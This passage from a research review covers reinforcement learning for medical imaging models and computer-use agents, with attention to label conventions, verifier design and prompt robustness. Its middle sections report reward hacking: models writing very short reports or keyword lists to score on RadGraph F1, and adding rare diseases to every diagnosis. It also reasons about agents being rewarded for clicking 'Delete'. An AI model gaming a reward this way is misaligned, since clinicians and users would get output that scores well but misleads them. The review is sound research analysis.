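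The closest experiment to this question compares two ways of labelling chest X-rays. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, a medical model, on 2,000 examples and then trained it with GRPO on another 1,000. The labels followed the conventions of CheXpert, a dataset with 14 categories. GRPO raised the average F1 score on CheXpert from 0.282 to 0.346, but lowered it from 0.299 to 0.243 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which are labelled under different rules.

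Berger and colleagues think the model learned the labelling convention instead of general signs of disease. The contrast between the gain on CheXpert and the fall on the NIH test is weaker than it looks, because the NIH test uses only nine of the 14 categories. On those nine, the CheXpert score rose from 0.264 to 0.274 (own arithmetic). Almost two-thirds of the original gain came from lung opacity, which the NIH test leaves out. The score still fell on the NIH test, but the two datasets also come from different hospitals and patients, which may explain part of the fall. Relabelling the same X-rays under both conventions would show how much the labels matter.

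A faulty verifier can cause a different problem. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, point out that a verifier usually gives zero both to a wrong answer and to a right answer in the wrong format. If correctness and format are independent, the share of the reward's variance that reflects correctness is

$$\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f\,p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of a right answer and $p_f$ the probability of the right format. With both at 50%, the share is 67%. If the format is right 95% of the time, the share rises to 95% (own arithmetic).

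Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical questions, then tested it with its usual instructions and with paraphrases of them. Their method, PIRL, separates format errors from wrong answers in the reward and trains the model to respond consistently when instructions are altered. VQA-RAD contains questions about radiology images, and PathVQA contains questions about pathology images.

| Training | VQA-RAD, usual | VQA-RAD, reworded | PathVQA, usual | PathVQA, reworded |
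|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 66.3 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| GRPO | 73.5 | 71.2 | 48.1 | 41.4 |
| GRPO, five instruction templates | 71.0 | 69.7 | 45.8 | 43.2 |
| PIRL | 72.6 | 73.4 | 49.3 | 48.5 |

After ordinary GRPO, changing the prompt's wording erased the whole gain on PathVQA. This could matter in a hospital, where staff phrase questions differently. But much of the problem seems to come from training with a single set of instructions, since training with five templates reduced the loss from 6.7 points to 2.6. The drop was also smaller in Qwen3-VL-8B, at 1.8 points. Tang and colleagues tested PIRL's components only on exam questions and acknowledge that the test does not isolate the effect of the new reward.

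Rewards for writing X-ray reports are easier to exploit, because many reports can be correct. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for locating parts of the chest and describing each one. When they rewarded only location, the model put boxes in the right places but repeated the same findings. When they rewarded only the findings, it attached correct findings to the wrong parts, and its score was lower than with no reward. They therefore counted a finding only if its box had an IoU above 0.25.

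RadGraph F1, a common score for radiology reports, measures how many clinical terms and relations match a reference report. Using it as a reward led to very short reports in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In an example from *REVA-PO* (2026), it ranked an incoherent list of medical keywords above a more useful report. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes text models that exploited a diagnostic reward by adding rare diseases to every case. Correct reference reports or diagnoses would not prevent these failures, because they come from the design of the rewards.

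A model can learn to report disease too often even from correctly labeled data if the data includes too few normal images. The models in *GRASP* (2026), trained with both reinforcement learning and supervised answers, sometimes reported abnormalities in normal images, which were scarce in their training data.

### Clicks with consequences

For agents that operate computers, the danger from wrong labels is inferred from how click rewards work. Xu and colleagues found that a model could keep much of its improvement on ScreenSpot despite many wrong boxes, but ScreenSpot uses still images, so a wrong click has no consequences. In a real application, clicking an empty area usually does nothing, but clicking "Delete" instead of "Archive" may destroy a file.

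Experiments with random boxes probably underestimate this risk because the model seldom clicks inside them. If an annotator marks "Delete" as the target for "Archive", any rollout that clicks "Delete" earns a reward. A loose box around "Archive" can also reward some clicks on "Delete". If the buttons are 10 pixels apart and the box extends 20 pixels too far, it covers the nearest 10 pixels of "Delete".

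Small losses of accuracy also add up over a long task. If an agent makes 20 clicks per task and each has a 99% chance of being right, 18% of tasks will contain at least one wrong click. At 98%, 33% will (own arithmetic, assuming independent errors). Many of those clicks will be easy to undo, but the ones that send a message or complete a purchase may not be.

Correctly labeled data can also omit situations the model will face. If every training example has a target to click, the model never earns a reward for stopping or asking the user, even though the right button will sometimes be missing in practice.

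Researchers could test these inferences by training some agents on labels that mark a button next to the correct one and others on labels that mark random wrong boxes. They could then run both groups in live applications that can be reset, as Yuan and colleagues did to compare clicks, and count the files deleted, messages sent and purchases made by mistake.
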